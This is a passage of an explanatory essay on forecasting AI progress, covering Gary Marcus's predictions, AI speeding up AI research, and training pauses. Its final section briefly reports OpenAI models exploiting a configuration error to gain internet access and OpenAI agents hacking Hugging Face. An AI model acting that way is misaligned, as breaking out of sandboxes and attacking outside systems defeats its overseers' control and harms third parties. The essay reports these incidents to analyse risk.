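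If he meant that learning-based AI would soon stop improving, the later growth in METR's time horizons shows that he was wrong. Reasoning, one of the weaknesses he listed, also improved greatly.

A narrower version of his claim, that scale alone would not be enough, has held up better. The gains in reasoning came largely from a new kind of training, not just from larger models.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus graded his own earlier article and marked most of its claims "still true". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but said the article had been about obstacles to general intelligence. He was right that radiologists still had jobs, although Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outperform them within five years. But he also wrote that self-driving cars had seen no commercial rollout,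 when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Many of his other claims concern "genuine" understanding or AI that people can "really trust". He never said what score or achievement would show these claims to be false, so later results can't settle them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. Historical growth rates reflect little of this effect, because AI systems could do hardly any research until recently.

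Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

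The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster research gets. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the total gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

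For the trend, the important question is whether this feedback can sustain itself. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next models better again. Each round could also bring a smaller gain than the last, because good ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. With their estimates, the condition is

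*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists estimate that both have tripled each year, so *r* is 1. The variable *u* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch's index, and the factor 6.5 converts better algorithms into index points. The condition therefore requires *u* to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

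To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model appeared in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. To meet it, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

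Nine per cent is probably too high, because the economists think the survey answer is very likely an overestimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If the true gain was twofold, *u* falls to about 4%.

But the threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure for *r* and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold survey answer would exceed. On the other hand, the threshold may need to be raised if total research effort is growing much faster than the economists assumed, because each unit of effort would then be producing less progress. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted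 to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback can speed up progress considerably without being self-sustaining. At 9% per point, the left side of the condition is about 0.56. Each gain then leads to another 56% as large, and so on, so the total approaches 2.3 times the original gain. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold. The speedup could also have other causes, such as faster growth in computing power.

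The feedback may weaken as AI finishes the easier work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots that reach only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder reports that METR tested something similar on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with each 1% improvement taking roughly 16 hours of human work. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 on the task, but made only small contributions.

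Better algorithms may also help only if training compute keeps growing. The economists consider an extreme version in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, automated researchers can't raise capability by improving algorithms until someone builds more data centres.

On the other hand, AI's research skills are improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. Their success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the benchmark. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. *When AI Builds AI*,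 a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also stop a trend on purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened its defences and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had also paused some training that summer, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

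Pauses this short would not be visible on METR's chart. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, losing 11 days leaves it about 6% lower than it would have been, which is far less than the uncertainty in individual estimates, often a factor of two. A year's pause by every leading developer would leave it at about one-seventh of what it would have been. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the line would shift to the right without changing its slope. In practice, developers could partly catch up by using ideas and chips accumulated during the pause, or fall further behind if investors had left.

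A long pause would need far more agreement than exists now. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace but argued that companies could manage it themselves. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In his newsletter, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help them pace AI progress.

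A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which is one reason Anthropic has asked for a global mechanism that would let each developer verify that the others had stopped too. Without one, safety pauses will probably remain short. But OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents involving its own agents, and more capable agents could cause worse incidents. Rapid progress may therefore make a longer interruption more likely, and forecasters can't estimate that chance from years when AI systems were too weak to cause such incidents.
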